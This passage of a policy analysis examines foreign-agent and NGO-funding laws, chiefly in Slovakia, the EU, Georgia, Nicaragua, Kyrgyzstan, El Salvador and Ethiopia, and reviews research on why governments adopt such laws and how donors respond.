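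Slovakia's first draft had a special category for foreign-funded groups, but the law that parliament passed did not. Pousadela lists Slovakia among the countries that moved ahead with foreign-agent laws, which describes the draft better than the final law. Dropping the category protected the government from the most obvious objection under EU law, since the 2020 judgment had depended on Hungary treating foreign donations differently from domestic ones.

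Despite the change, Slovakia's Constitutional Court declared the law unconstitutional in December 2025, and the disputed provisions ceased to apply when the court published its judgment in February 2026. A national court can review a law directly under its own country's constitution, whether or not any money crosses a border.

Two weeks after the judgment appeared, the government announced a large audit of how NGOs worked and where their money came from. It told state authorities to step up checks under their existing powers, in areas including public funding, procurement, labour law and data protection. Kalin, a political scientist who has run survey experiments on such restrictions, argues that citizens may find this kind of pressure harder to recognise and resist.

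Some of these checks are reasonable. A charity that spends public money should expect someone to look at its invoices, and NGOs have to obey labour law like any other employer. The problem is how authorities choose which groups to inspect. If labour inspectors visit the health charity in March and data-protection officials visit in May, each agency can cite a proper legal basis. The charity would have to show that they came because of its views on hospital policy, and the evidence would probably be in internal government documents.

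The audit is also difficult to challenge as a whole, because inspections under older laws produce separate decisions and a group has to contest each one on its own facts. Opponents of the 2025 law, by contrast, could ask the Constitutional Court to examine a single text. Hungary made a similar move in 2021, when it replaced its register with audits of groups selected by size, though it passed a new law to do so.

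### The European Commission's own proposal

On 12 December 2023, the day Hungary's parliament passed the sovereignty Act, the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying for "third countries", meaning states outside the EU. It would require people and organisations to register if they try to influence policy, legislation or public decisions in the EU on behalf of a foreign government. Member states would have to write these rules into their own law.

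The directive's agency trigger is narrow. It covers lobbying for foreign governments and for bodies whose actions can be attributed to them, so a purely private foundation is not a foreign principal. A general grant does not count as payment for lobbying if the group would have received it whether or not it lobbied. The health charity would have to register if a Swiss government agency paid it to lobby the Hungarian government for a change in the law on medicines, but not if the agency only helped to pay its rent.

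Consultancies and companies have the same duties as nonprofits. Those who register must keep records of their contracts and declare what they are paid, and much of this information goes into a public register. The Commission's text requires states to present the information neutrally, so that registration does not stigmatise anyone, and it does not require a label on publications. Penalties are limited to administrative fines, which for a nonprofit cannot exceed 1% of its annual budget. States may not add stricter requirements within the directive's scope.

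More than 200 civil society groups opposed the plan before the Commission published it. They mainly feared that governments with harsher laws could defend them by saying that Brussels was doing the same. The Commission answered that its proposal was not a foreign-agent law, because it did not label or ban anyone and did not treat foreign funding as suspicious.

The Commission's description of its text is fair, but it does not fully answer the objection. Russia and Georgia had already used FARA as cover in this way, and a government looking for a precedent will not look closely at the definition of a lobbying service. The ban on stricter national rules is a better argument for the Commission, because it would stop a government from creating a harsher register for the same lobbying. But the ban covers only work for foreign governments, so it would have done little for the groups that Hungary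 attacked over grants from Soros's private foundations.

The proposal is close to the kind of disclosure rule that Robinson thought easiest to justify. It needed the approval of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law, and had not received it by the end of 2025.

### Rejected and untested designs

| Design | Example | Position in the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Register and label for any group above a low funding threshold | Hungary, 2017 | Rejected by the EU Court |
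| Foreign money treated as proof of foreign control | Russia, 2012 | Rejected by the European Court of Human Rights |
| Extra reporting duties for NGOs, whatever the source of their money | Slovakia, 2025 | Annulled by Slovakia's Constitutional Court |
| Office that investigates and publishes | Hungary, 2023 | Unlawful according to the Advocate General; no known judgment |
| Blacklist with permits for foreign money | Hungarian bill, 2025 | Never enacted |
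| Audits by size, or under existing powers | Hungary, 2021; Slovakia, 2026 | No EU Court ruling |
| Register of lobbying for foreign governments | European Commission proposal, 2023 | Untested |

The three designs that courts have rejected all set out their burdens in the text of a law, which made them easier to challenge. A case against the Slovak audit would need evidence of how officials chose which groups to inspect and how the inspections burdened them.

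No judge has reviewed the blacklist, but it would have been the easiest of the remaining designs to strike down because it presumed that foreign money was dangerous. The lobbying register would probably fare best, since it requires proof of a link to a foreign government and does not label anyone. A challenge to it would more likely concern a borderline case, such as a university institute that receives a grant from a foreign ministry and then briefs members of parliament on the research the grant funded.

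## Georgia and other countries, 2020–2026: registers, permits and taxes

Georgia belongs to the Council of Europe but not the EU, so the European Commission could not sue it at the EU's Court of Justice as it had sued Hungary. Georgians had seen how neighboring Russia used its foreign-agent law. When the ruling party, Georgian Dream, backed a bill in March 2023 to register foreign-funded groups and media as "agents of foreign influence", large crowds protested and the party withdrew it.

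The party brought the bill back in spring 2024. According to *Transparency of foreign influence bill table again* (Richter, 2024), the new draft replaced "agent of foreign influence" with "organisation pursuing the interests of a foreign power" and made no other changes. Opponents called it "the Russian law" and protested again for weeks. Parliament passed it on 14 May, President Salome Zourabichvili vetoed it, and parliament overrode the veto on 28 May.

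### The law of 2024

The Parliament of Georgia's *Law of Georgia on Transparency of Foreign Influence* (2024) covers nonprofits, broadcasters, newspaper owners and news sites that get more than 20% of their income from a "foreign power" in a calendar year. For media, only non-commercial income counts. The law defines "foreign power" to include foreign governments, anyone who is not a Georgian citizen, and any organisation formed under foreign or international law. Even a small donation to a charity from a foreign student living in Tbilisi therefore counts as income from a foreign power.

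Income is foreign if it comes from a Georgian organisation that has itself received income from abroad, and the wording does not require it to be the same money. A gift to the health charity from a Georgian winery that exports to Germany could therefore be foreign income. Income from an unidentified source also counts, which would include the coins in the charity's collecting box.

In some ways the law is milder than Russia's. It has a threshold, it does not make groups label their publications, and its penalties are fines. The fine for avoiding registration is 25,000 lari, about $9,330. But officials checking a group can demand personal data and confidential information, other than state secrets, from anyone who holds it. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) describes a disability rights organisation that considered registering but decided against it when it saw that the Justice Ministry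 wanted medical data about the people it helped, which it had no legal right to hand over.

Most of the groups the government had in mind refused to register. At the start of 2026 Georgia had 3,987 active noncommercial organisations, of which 385 were on the register. Many of the others probably had little or no foreign money, so these figures don't give the refusal rate. The 136 organisations that jointly challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights are a better indication, and only three of them registered. The ministry could have registered the rest without their consent and fined them. By 20 February 2026 it had not fined any group for refusing, according to *Report on Developments in Georgia in Respect of Human Rights* (Grzebyk, 2026), an inquiry for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

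### A translation of FARA

Parliament, by then a one-party body, adopted a second law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, on 1 April 2025. The explanatory note argued that the 2024 law had failed because most groups with large foreign funding would rather face its penalties than register. It also said the new American administration had confirmed that foreign aid was often misused to support "revolutionary scenarios", including in Georgia. It concluded that the best solution was "an exact analogue" of the American FARA. The *Opinion on the Law of Georgia "Foreign Agents Registration Act"* (2025), from the Council of Europe's Expert Council on NGO Law, points out that the note gave no evidence for the claim about revolutions.

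The government's first argument has some merit, since a disclosure law reveals little if most of the groups it targets ignore it. But the government introduced prison terms without first fining anyone under the 2024 law.

Most of the new act is a translation of FARA. The Parliament of Georgia's *Law of Georgia Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) covers the same four kinds of work and sets the same ten-day deadline for registering and the same maximum prison sentence of five years. The drafters kept the figure of 10,000 for the largest fine but changed dollars to lari, which reduced it to about $3,600. They also kept a reference to "interstate or foreign commerce", although Georgia has no states, and a heading about "political propaganda", a term that remains in only a few places in FARA.

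The American and Georgian definitions of an agent, however, differ in an important way. In the US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the words "financed, or subsidized" describe an intermediary who passes orders on to the agent, but in the Georgian text they seem to describe the agent.

In the official English version, "and" joins acting on foreign instructions to having foreign money, so an agent would need both and Georgia's act would be narrower than FARA. The Expert Council, which used an unofficial translation, thought that foreign financing alone could be a sufficient tie, and Human Rights Watch reads the act the same way. If they are right, foreign funding can replace the agency relationship that FARA requires, and the claim that the act is an exact copy is wrong on the point that matters most to nonprofits. The health charity might still fall outside the act, since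 a quarter of its income is hardly the "major part" that the clause requires, but a group funded mainly by foreign grants would be covered. The act also requires work for the foreign principal's benefit or in its interest, but the Expert Council thought that merely spending the grant in Georgia could meet that condition.

Georgia's exemptions look slightly broader than the American ones because they include charitable work. As in the United States, a group must do only exempt work to qualify. The Georgian act also contains FARA's vague exemption for activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest, under a heading about private, non-political fundraising. The Expert Council concluded that this exemption would help few NGOs.

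The two laws differ more in the institutions around them.

| | FARA | Georgia's act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign financing | Describes an intermediary | May be enough to make the recipient an agent |
| Meaning of "request" | Narrowed by an appeals court in 1982 | No known ruling |
| Enforcement | Justice Department | Anti-Corruption Bureau, then the State Audit Office from March 2026 |
| Registered agents | About 540 in April 2025, some 5% of them nonprofits | 12 in December 2025 |
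| Foreign grants to nonprofits | No general permit rule | Government must approve them |

The American figures come from ICNL's *Georgia* (2025), a brief from the centre that published Robinson's survey. Many American nonprofits take foreign grants and campaign on public questions without registering, and the few that have registered include overseas branches of foreign political parties. In Georgia, officials applied the act to nonprofits from the start. In the summer of 2025 the Anti-Corruption Bureau wrote to at least seven organisations, asking why they had not registered and warning that they risked criminal liability. Five told Human Rights Watch that they had replied with detailed legal arguments and received no answer.

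The Venice Commission reviewed the act in October 2025 and recommended repeal. According to Civil.ge's *Venice Commission Slams Georgia's Foreign Funding Laws, Calls for Repeal, Revision*, the Commission said that matching an American text proves nothing by itself, because the case law and institutions around a statute also matter. It also found that the Anti-Corruption Bureau had too much discretion and too little independence. Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of parliament, replied that the Commission now produced political conclusions instead of legal ones, according to the broadcaster Imedi (2025). Perhaps he has grounds for distrusting the Commission, but his reply does not explain who in Georgia would limit the act as American judges have limited FARA.

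The Georgian act has nearly the same wording as the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). If that wording is dangerous in Georgia but tolerable in the United States, something else must protect American nonprofits, which is awkward for critics of the Georgian act. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) accepts this point and calls FARA overbroad, vague and unsuitable as a model for any country.

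### Permission for foreign grants

The act led to few registrations and, as far as Human Rights Watch reports, no prosecutions. A permit rule from the same month had more effect. Under amendments to the Law on Grants, a foreign donor must get the government's approval before making a grant, and a group that took an unapproved grant faced a fine of twice its value. A decree made approval depend on whether the grant fits the government's programme, its strategic documents and "the state's interests". In June 2025 parliament extended the rule to technical and expert help.

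In a third round of changes on 4 March 2026, parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to six years in prison, to receive or use a foreign grant without approval. A court can also dissolve an organisation that breaks the rule. According to ICNL's *Amendments to Georgia's Law on Grants and Related Legislation* (2026), the definition of a grant now includes money that someone "may" use to influence policy, so a donor cannot avoid the rule by leaving the purpose open. It also covers some payments for services, and money that a foreign organisation sends to its own office in Georgia. Groups that already held foreign grants had one month to ask permission to spend what was left.

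A Danish foundation that wants to renew its grant to the health charity in Tbilisi must send the government the draft agreement and wait for an answer. If the charity starts the project before then, its director risks prison. The charity also cannot safely pay a Danish epidemiologist to write a report urging Georgia to change its vaccination policy, even with Georgian donations, because the amendments separately ban paying foreigners for work on "a political issue related to Georgia". Archil Gorduladze, who presented the package, defended the ban on paid lobbying abroad by saying that only the government may speak for Georgia on Georgian matters. *The Legal Affairs Committee Supported Amendments to the Law On Grants* (Parliament of Georgia, 2026) quotes him as adding that even the president needs the government's consent to do so internationally. That may be a fair description of diplomacy,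 but the restrictions could also affect an epidemiologist who criticises a vaccine schedule without claiming to speak for the state.

Other parts of the package have little to do with grants. People employed by organisations with more than 20% foreign income may not join a political party for eight years. A business that engages in public political activity unrelated to its main trade can be fined 20,000 lari, and a repeat offence is a crime. Systematic calls for mass disobedience, or other acts meant to make state institutions seem illegitimate, can bring three years in prison if they harm or threaten the country's interests. In January parliament had already set a sentence of 9 to 12 years for laundering money connected with political activity. Human Rights Watch warns that prosecutors could use this against groups that try to get round the permit rule, since the authorities can treat an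 unapproved grant as illegal income.

The government told Human Rights Watch how it had used the permit rule between April 2025 and June 2026.

| Decision | Applications | Value in lari |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 177 | More than 60 million |
| Rejected | 10 | About 5 million (the remainder) |
| Still under review | 35 | More than 44.2 million |
| Total | 222 | About 109 million |

The approval rate was 80%, but the undecided applications were on average nearly four times as large as the approved ones and made up about 40% of the money. An official can stop a large grant without refusing it, because the group cannot spend the money while it waits. The figures also leave out grants that donors never applied for. Grzebyk reported that many donors had stopped funding Georgian groups directly after the rule came in.

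The prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, told Grzebyk that the government approves grants that have no "political content". It has refused several, including grants for a British embassy project for four groups to monitor the 2025 local elections, and for healthcare and harm reduction services run by an LGBT rights organisation. The LGBT organisation's director said officials gave no explanation. The rules do not require them to give detailed reasons, which makes a refusal hard to challenge.

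Georgia had at first promised to replace foreign funding for civil society with state grants, and in April 2025 the government set up a State Grant Management Agency to distribute them. In September 2026 Kobakhidze announced that the agency would close by the end of the year (The Messenger, *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says*, 2026). He called NGOs "an artificial phenomenon" invented for foreign political intervention, and said the state would be wrong to create and fund them itself. Officials had earlier objected to secrecy and foreign money, but this argument applies equally to a group that publishes all its accounts and takes only Georgian donations.

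### Frozen accounts

For some groups, the hardest measure to survive was a freeze on their bank accounts, which did not depend on any of these laws. Early in 2025 prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into alleged sabotage during the street protests that began in 2024. In March a court froze the accounts of five organisations that had given protesters legal or financial help, in some cases by paying their fines. In August seven more organisations had their accounts frozen, including the election monitor International Society of Fair Elections and Democracy, the Social Justice Center and the Civil Society Foundation.

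Officials said the seven had spent project money to support violent demonstrators. A representative of one group said the judge's evidence was the purchase of 30 gas masks and protective goggles, along with several flags. The equipment, the representative said, was for staff who monitored the protests or attended them peacefully. The state would be entitled to investigate a group that financed attacks on police. But by July 2026, well over a year after the first freeze, prosecutors had not charged any organisation or its representatives in the case.

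One of the groups had raised enough money to operate until the end of 2026 but could not use it. Its representative told Human Rights Watch that, of everything since 2024, "the asset freezing was the most severe for us." A group required to register still has time to object, raise money elsewhere or sue, but a group with a frozen account cannot pay its staff at the end of the month.

### What happened to Georgian groups

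For a report published in July 2026, Human Rights Watch interviewed 15 activists, lawyers and NGO leaders, analysed the new laws and wrote to officials, who answered only in part. Fifteen people cannot represent several thousand organisations, and those who speak to a human rights group are likely to be critics of the government. The report is strongest where it relies on legal texts, court orders and government figures. The interviews are more useful for showing how the laws change everyday decisions.

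Knowledge Café, a community centre, turned down a foreign donor's equipment for programming and robotics workshops to avoid attracting attention. Grlz Wave, a feminist media outlet, returned money to several donors and paid a lawyer $2,000 to answer one official demand for information. A group that did register pays a law firm $400 a month to help it comply. In the Kakheti region, a foundation that had criticised the foreign-agent law lost the lease on its state-owned premises, where it had taught and helped about 1,000 people a year.

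Broader counts also show organisations shrinking or closing. Of the 136 organisations in the Strasbourg case, 109 said they had trouble raising money or could not raise any, and 97 had lost some or all of their staff. A Georgian research group found that only 37 of 114 community organisations active in 2024 were still operating in 2025. In an unpublished study by the Social Justice Center, based on interviews with 100 civil society representatives, 94% of organisations had cut their activities. The Center's own accounts were among those frozen, so it is not a neutral observer. None of these counts separates the effects of the laws from those of the account freezes or the sharp fall in international aid, which reduced budgets in many countries at the same time.

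Still, aid cuts do not explain why groups refused money that donors were offering, or why the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, one of the country's main legal defence organisations, suspended free legal aid after the amendments of March 2026. Even Sputnik Georgia, a Russian state outlet, wrote in September that many leading NGOs had practically stopped working because of difficulties with grants, and had closed projects that helped the public. In the same article, Kobakhidze said the effort to make foreign influence transparent had brought results.

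### Nicaragua, Kyrgyzstan and El Salvador

Nicaragua passed its foreign-agent law in 2020 and went on to close organisations in bulk. CIVICUS's *Cutting civil society's lifeline* puts the total at more than 5,600, about 80% of those that once operated there. It describes the law as one part of a larger set of repressive measures, so not every closure should be attributed to the register. A state can dissolve groups without registering them as foreign agents, and the law was more useful for delegitimising foreign-funded groups before closing them.

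Kyrgyzstan's 2024 law is the closest to the Russian original. It applies under the same conditions as Russia's 2012 law but uses the term "foreign representative" instead of "foreign agent". Just Security's *Distorted Laws on "Foreign Agents" Threaten Democracy* reports that the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, spoke of "preventive measures" against pro-Western NGOs in Central Asia not long before the law passed. The timing suggests that Moscow may have asked for the law but does not show that it did. Long-established human rights organisations closed soon after the law passed.

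El Salvador's law of May 2025 adds a 30% tax on foreign payments to registered agents, down from 40% in the 2021 bill. A foundation that wants the health charity to have $70,000 to spend has to send $100,000, and the other $30,000 goes to the government whose hospitals the charity may be criticising. The tax is in one way less restrictive than Georgia's permit rule, since the charity gets most of the money without first asking an official. But many donors have rules against using charitable grants to pay taxes to a foreign government, so the tax may stop their grants much as a refused permit would.

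### Protest, refusal, lawsuits and exile

Protest and diplomatic pressure have delayed several of these bills. Georgian Dream withdrew its bill in 2023 but passed it 14 months later. International pressure blocked El Salvador's bill in 2021, but the government revived it and quickly passed it in 2025. In Kyrgyzstan, pressure changed the draft but did not prevent the law. Groups could use the delays to save money, find lawyers or move their data, but in all three countries the same leaders stayed in power and could try again. In Hungary, the Sovereignty Protection Office disappeared after voters replaced the government.

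Just Security's article draws on a year of conversations with activists, lawyers and experts in Central Asia, Europe, Latin America and Russia. It recommends preparing before a bill appears, because smear campaigns often come first and parliaments can then move fast. It credits the slogan "Russian law" with helping to bring Georgians out to protest, because the slogan tied a technical bill to their hopes of joining the EU. The government kept the law even though it effectively froze the country's progress towards EU membership.

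Refusing to register worked at first. Most of Georgia's prominent watchdogs stayed off the 2024 register, and no fines followed. But the government then cited the refusals to justify a law with prison terms. Even so, registering may not have been safer, because the permit rule applies whether or not a group is registered, and the government's later statements give little reason to think that compliance would have satisfied it.

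Lawsuits have been slow. The Council of Europe's Venice Commission submitted its *Amicus curiae brief for the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) in the Strasbourg case, *Georgian Young Lawyers' Association and Others v. Georgia*. Opponents also went to Georgia's Constitutional Court, where the Public Defender of Georgia filed a brief on the label, the vague concept of foreign funding and access to personal data. Neither court appears to have ruled. The applicants in Strasbourg have a strong case, since the court has already ruled against Russia's laws twice and Georgia, unlike Russia, is still a member of the Council of Europe. But a judgment on the 2024 law would leave in place the permit rule and the criminal penalties added since. Dozens of groups went to Georgian courts to resist demands for information under the grants law, and all of them lost.

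Appealing to outsiders also carries a risk. In April 2026 the State Security Service questioned Ucha Nanuashvili, a former public defender, because he had given Grzebyk information for her report. Investigators made him sign an agreement not to discuss the details. In October 2026 the Venice Commission concluded that the March amendments restrict political opposition without protecting Georgia from foreign interference, according to The Messenger's *Venice Commission Says Georgia's New Laws Restrict Democratic Freedoms* (2026). The government had declined to take part in the Commission's review, as it had the year before.

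Two Georgian researchers who studied Russian influence operations moved abroad after police raided their homes in October 2024 and a court froze their accounts. In El Salvador, the 2025 law, along with a wider crackdown, drove out many of the human rights defenders, journalists and lawyers who had stayed through earlier threats. Exiles can still publish and collect evidence, but they cannot easily run a clinic, accompany someone to a police station or watch a polling place. Georgia has also tried to restrict work done from abroad. Under the March 2026 amendments, an organisation registered abroad needs the Georgian government's approval for its grants if its work substantially concerns Georgia. Georgian police cannot enforce this rule outside the country, but they can enforce it against any employee who returns.

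## What studies have measured, 2009–2026

In Georgia, the effects of the new laws are hard to distinguish from those of frozen accounts and falling aid. Political scientists have tried to separate causes like these by comparing many countries over many years. Others have followed groups in Ethiopia before and after a harsh law. In 2026, a set of survey experiments tested whether targeting foreign-funded groups makes restrictions more popular.

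### Which governments pass these laws

Christensen and Weinstein (2013), in *Defunding Dissent*, collected the NGO laws of nearly 100 countries. In 2011, 12 banned foreign funding for NGOs, 39 restricted it and 47 left it unrestricted, according to their *Supplementary Figures for “Defunding Dissent”* (2013). Twenty countries had introduced funding restrictions since 2002, while only five had changed their limits on political advocacy. The share with bans or restrictions, 51 of 98, can't be generalized to all countries because the sources were largely watchdog reports, which focus on countries with problems.

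Christensen and Weinstein argue that governments restrict foreign money when they feel vulnerable at home, and hold back when they fear retaliation from abroad. Their data fit the first claim. Most countries with open and clean elections had no restrictions, while most of those that kept the opposition out or rigged the vote did. The evidence for the second is more indirect. Among the less democratic countries that received an above-average amount of American military aid per person, more than 60% had restrictions, perhaps because their governments expected Washington to tolerate them. But these comparisons ignore the order of events. A country that restricted funding in 1995 and rigged an election in 2008 would count in favour of the theory, although the supposed cause came 13 years after the effect.

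In *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), Dupuy, Ron and Prakash examined what preceded the adoption of laws restricting foreign aid to NGOs in 153 low- and middle-income countries from 1993 to 2012. Thirty-nine of the countries adopted such laws. Countries that received more aid were more likely to pass one. An increase of one log unit, which usually means about 2.7 times as much aid, raised the probability by 6.7%, and by 11% in combination with competitive elections. The researchers argue that leaders see foreign grants as help for their opponents and cut them off soon after winning a competitive election. Russia's 2012 law, which followed Putin's return to the presidency, fits this pattern.

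The effect is small if the 6.7% is a relative increase. With 39 adoptions among 153 countries in 20 years, the average country had about a 1.3% chance of passing a law in any given year, and the extra aid would have raised that to about 1.4%.

In *The Assault on Civil Society*, Chaudhry (2022) studied when governments use laws against NGOs and when they use violence. She covered every country with at least 500,000 people from 1990 to 2013, and counted attacks on activists using Amnesty International's reports.

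| As this rises | Barriers to foreign funding | Limits on NGOs' political activity | Violence against activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition in elections | More likely | More likely | No clear link |
| Protests in the previous year | No clear link | No clear link | More |
| Democracy score | Less likely | Less likely | Less |
| Dependence on foreign aid | Less likely | No clear link | Less |
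| Share of neighbours with such rules | More likely | More likely | Not tested |

Each row shows the effect of one factor while the others stay the same, so the first and third rows don't contradict each other, even though competitive elections are part of democracy. By her estimates, each step up a seven-point scale of electoral competition raises the odds of a funding barrier by about 31%, provided that the country is no more democratic in other respects. The governments most likely to adopt a barrier are therefore those that could lose an election but face few other constraints, such as Georgia's in 2024. However, the two scales overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate, which makes the exact size of either effect unreliable.

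Chaudhry thinks that governments respond to protests with violence because laws take too long to pass, and that they use laws against slower threats such as an approaching election. The data support the link between protest and violence, but they do not show that protests make governments less likely to legislate, because that estimate is too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

Chaudhry also interviewed officials and activists in India. In 1974 an NGO called Citizens for Democracy helped bring down Bihar's state government and then began a national campaign. In 1976 India passed its first law on foreign contributions. During the Kashmir insurgency that began in the late 1980s, the state used violence against human rights activists. These cases fit the theory well, but the stricter Indian law of 2010 fits less well. Chaudhry links that law partly to the rise of a party formed by anti-corruption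 activists, which did not exist until 2012.

Studies disagree about whether aid makes restrictive laws more or less likely. Dupuy and colleagues found that more aid made a law more likely, while Chaudhry found that countries which depended on aid were less likely to block foreign funding. She mentions a Kyrgyz bill modelled on Russia's law, which parliament rejected in 2016 after members pointed out that foreign organisations paid for health care, schools and farming. Kyrgyzstan passed a similar law in 2024. Both findings could be true if the first reflects total aid and the second reflects dependence on it. India can receive a great deal of aid and hardly depend on it, whereas a small, poor country may depend heavily on a modest sum. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Christensen and Weinstein also measured aid as a share of the economy and found more restrictions where it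 was high. Their comparison did not adjust for wealth or democracy, however, and the studies used different samples. On present evidence it would be unwise to assume that aid either restrains governments from passing these laws or provokes them to do so.

Researchers agree more widely that governments copy each other. Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, extended Christensen and Weinstein's data to 2016 and tested whether restrictions spread across 96 countries because governments were reacting to mass protests in nearby countries or because they were following the example of nearby governments. They found almost no sign that nearby protests mattered, but one extra restriction in a region's average was associated with about twice as many restrictions in the country itself.

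Neighbouring countries often have similar politics, so they might pass similar laws without copying each other. To look for copying, the researchers read 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa. Twenty of them, from 15 countries, contained provisions that closely resembled those in other countries' laws, some almost word for word. Eritrea, Ethiopia and Sudan, for instance, all borrowed from an Egyptian restriction. This is strong evidence that officials copied the wording but weaker evidence about why they wanted a law, since a government that has already decided to restrict NGOs will naturally look for a text to adapt, as Georgia's did with FARA.

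Glasius and colleagues also found no link between the size of domestic protests and new restrictions, although Russia's laws of 2006 and 2012 both followed large protests, abroad or at home. An average over 25 years can hide a few important cases. The statistical analyses in all four studies end in 2016 or earlier, so they do not cover the laws of Hungary, Georgia or El Salvador. European countries had added hardly any restrictions by then, and the results may not apply to governments subject to the EU's Court of Justice.

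### What happened to groups in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's Charities and Societies Proclamation of 2009, one of the laws that borrowed from Egypt, had unusually visible effects. In the 2005 election, an opposition coalition won 84% of the vote in the capital, Addis Ababa. According to *Closing Civic Space and Inclusive Development in Ethiopia* (Roberts 2019), the government stayed in power by force and blamed foreign-influenced civil society.

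Under Ethiopia's law, a local group that received more than 10% of its money from abroad could not work on human rights, women's equality, ethnic inclusion or voter education. A group that gave up this work could take any amount of foreign money, although people sometimes describe the rule as a 10% cap on foreign income. A second rule limited administrative spending to 30% of a group's income. The regulator counted training, research, monitoring and all travel as administration, so the rule also affected groups with only Ethiopian donors.

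The health charity, with a quarter of its income from abroad, could have kept running clinics but could not have campaigned against the mistreatment of women in hospitals. If it had sent a nurse to train midwives in a remote village, both her bus fare and the training would have counted as administration.

By 2011 the number of local NGOs on the national register had fallen by a quarter, from 2,275 to 1,701. The total including regional, religious and cultural organisations fell from 3,800 to 2,059. The number of international NGOs did not change, which Roberts finds ironic because the government had blamed foreign interests.

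These figures do not measure how much work stopped. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015) found in *Who Survived?* that most of Ethiopia's local human rights groups disappeared, but so did most of its "briefcase" NGOs, which existed mainly on paper to attract grants. Removing briefcase NGOs from a register does little harm and may do some good. Some losses are also missing from the register, because many surviving groups switched from rights work to permitted activities. Others changed only their wording, and some of Roberts's interviewees said they kept doing much the same work after renaming women's rights "women's empowerment".

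CIVICUS reports that the regulator shut ten groups in late 2012 and warned more than 400, and that at least 17 had closed or completely changed their purpose by 2019. That is far fewer than the 1,741 organisations that left the registers, presumably because the 17 are a minimum count of documented cases.

Events other than the NGO law could also explain the losses. Some donors had stopped making grants while they waited to see what the government would do, and their pause overlapped with the financial crisis of 2008. The government was also arresting journalists and opposition politicians under an anti-terrorism law. But a recession would not have hurt human rights groups while sparing food relief. Which groups disappeared is therefore better evidence of the NGO law's effect than how many did, although the arrests would also have frightened rights groups more than relief agencies.

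Ethiopia later eased its restrictions. In 2019, the year after Abiy Ahmed became prime minister, a new law removed the ban on foreign funding for human rights work and let groups appeal to the courts, according to *Reform in Reverse*, an opinion article on allAfrica. ICNL's *From Legal Reform to Institutional Practice* (2026) examined 11 organisations under the new rules. Ten called restored access to foreign money the most important change, and seven said they censored themselves less. Rights groups reported returning to work they had dropped or hidden.

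The work resumed when the rule ended, which supports the view that the old law had held the organisations back. But 11 organisations are a small sample, and a group that closed permanently in 2010 could not take part. ICNL, which commissioned the case studies, also campaigns for laws like the new one. The government became more tolerant in other ways at the same time, so the new law may not fully explain why the work resumed. According to ICNL, the register listed 2,460 local organisations by July 2021. That is more than before the 2009 law, but the two registers may not count the same types of group.

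Under the reform, international organisations, and local ones founded by foreigners who live abroad, still may not lobby political parties, educate voters or observe elections. The restriction now depends on who founded a group rather than who funds it. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that the regulator had suspended rights groups on vague and politicised grounds. One of them, CARD, said it had not received the written warning the law requires. The government has since drafted amendments that would stop groups from appealing against suspensions in court, although it may have softened them in October 2025 after groups objected.

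### What donors do

The simplest figures suggest that donors cut aid when a government restricts foreign funding. In the countries that Christensen and Weinstein classed as restricted, American economic aid fell from an average of nearly $50 million a year to less than $25 million after a new law. Grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, an independently run foundation funded by Congress, changed much less. *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?* (Dupuy and Prakash, 2018) used data on 134 countries from 1993 to 2012 and found that, after adjusting for other differences between them, aid from foreign governments was 32% lower after a country adopted a restrictive funding law.

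Neither figure proves that the laws caused the fall. If a president jails the opposition leader in March and signs an NGO law in June, and donors leave in the autumn, the data will show aid falling after the law, although the arrest may have driven the donors away. A government that already expects to lose its aid also has less to fear from passing such a law, so aid may fall after the law without the law having caused it. Researchers can adjust for arrests, wars or recessions only if someone has measured them in every country and year.

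Dupuy and Prakash (2020), in *Why Restrictive NGO Foreign Funding Laws Reduce Voter Turnout*, argue that laws restricting foreign funding of NGOs, which 13 African states have passed since 1990, keep people from voting. They give two reasons. Citizens take such a law as a sign that democracy is in decline and that the next election may be rigged, and NGOs without money do less to bring people together, which makes voters harder to mobilise. The first reason is open to doubt, because if democracy is in decline, citizens probably have other evidence of it and might have stayed at home even without the law.

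*The Effect of NGO Laws on Bilateral Aid Flows* (Springman and Wibbels, 2024) has the strongest design of the donor studies. Springman and Wibbels separated donors that spend a large share of their aid on elections, human rights and free media, such as Sweden and Norway, from those that mostly fund services and infrastructure, such as France and Japan. The final version covers aid from 19 donors to 110 countries between 2005 and 2019. For each donor and country affected by a law, they built a comparison from countries without one, weighted so that aid had followed a similar path before the law. If the two paths separate only after the law, an existing trend is a less likely explanation.

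One study found that after a country passed such a law, the donors most committed to democracy cut their spending on it by about 70%, or $3.3 million a year for the average donor and country. The cuts grew over the following five years. Other donors made no lasting change. The result was much the same after adjusting for unfair elections, attacks on journalists and other signs of democratic decline. That makes the law a more likely cause, though the cuts could still be a response to something else the government did that year that these measures didn't record.

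Across all donors, Dupuy and Prakash found that total aid fell by about a third, whereas the later study by Right, Springman and Wibbels found no significant fall. Dupuy and Prakash looked only at laws on foreign money, which block grants directly, while the later study included other restrictions on NGOs. The two studies also covered different years.

The second disagreement is about whether donors shift money to less sensitive causes. In *Are Donors Really Responding?*, Chaudhry and Heiss studied 148 countries from 1981 to 2013. They concluded that donors reduce aid to repressive countries, but also move some of the remainder from sensitive causes to ones the government can accept and send more of it through domestic NGOs than foreign ones. Right and colleagues found no matching rise in aid for services and infrastructure. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. If a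 donor stops paying for election monitors and starts paying to train women councillors, the change could count as a move to a safer cause in one study, while both activities count as democracy aid in the other.

A law's text is also a poor guide to what donors will do. Cambodia's 2015 NGO law did not explicitly limit foreign funding, yet all five of the donors most committed to democracy there cut their democracy aid by at least half. After Ethiopia's much harsher law, only two of five did. The Ethiopian government let donors negotiate exemptions for their own programmes, so total democracy aid held up fairly well, but donors sent it through international NGOs and dropped local rights groups.

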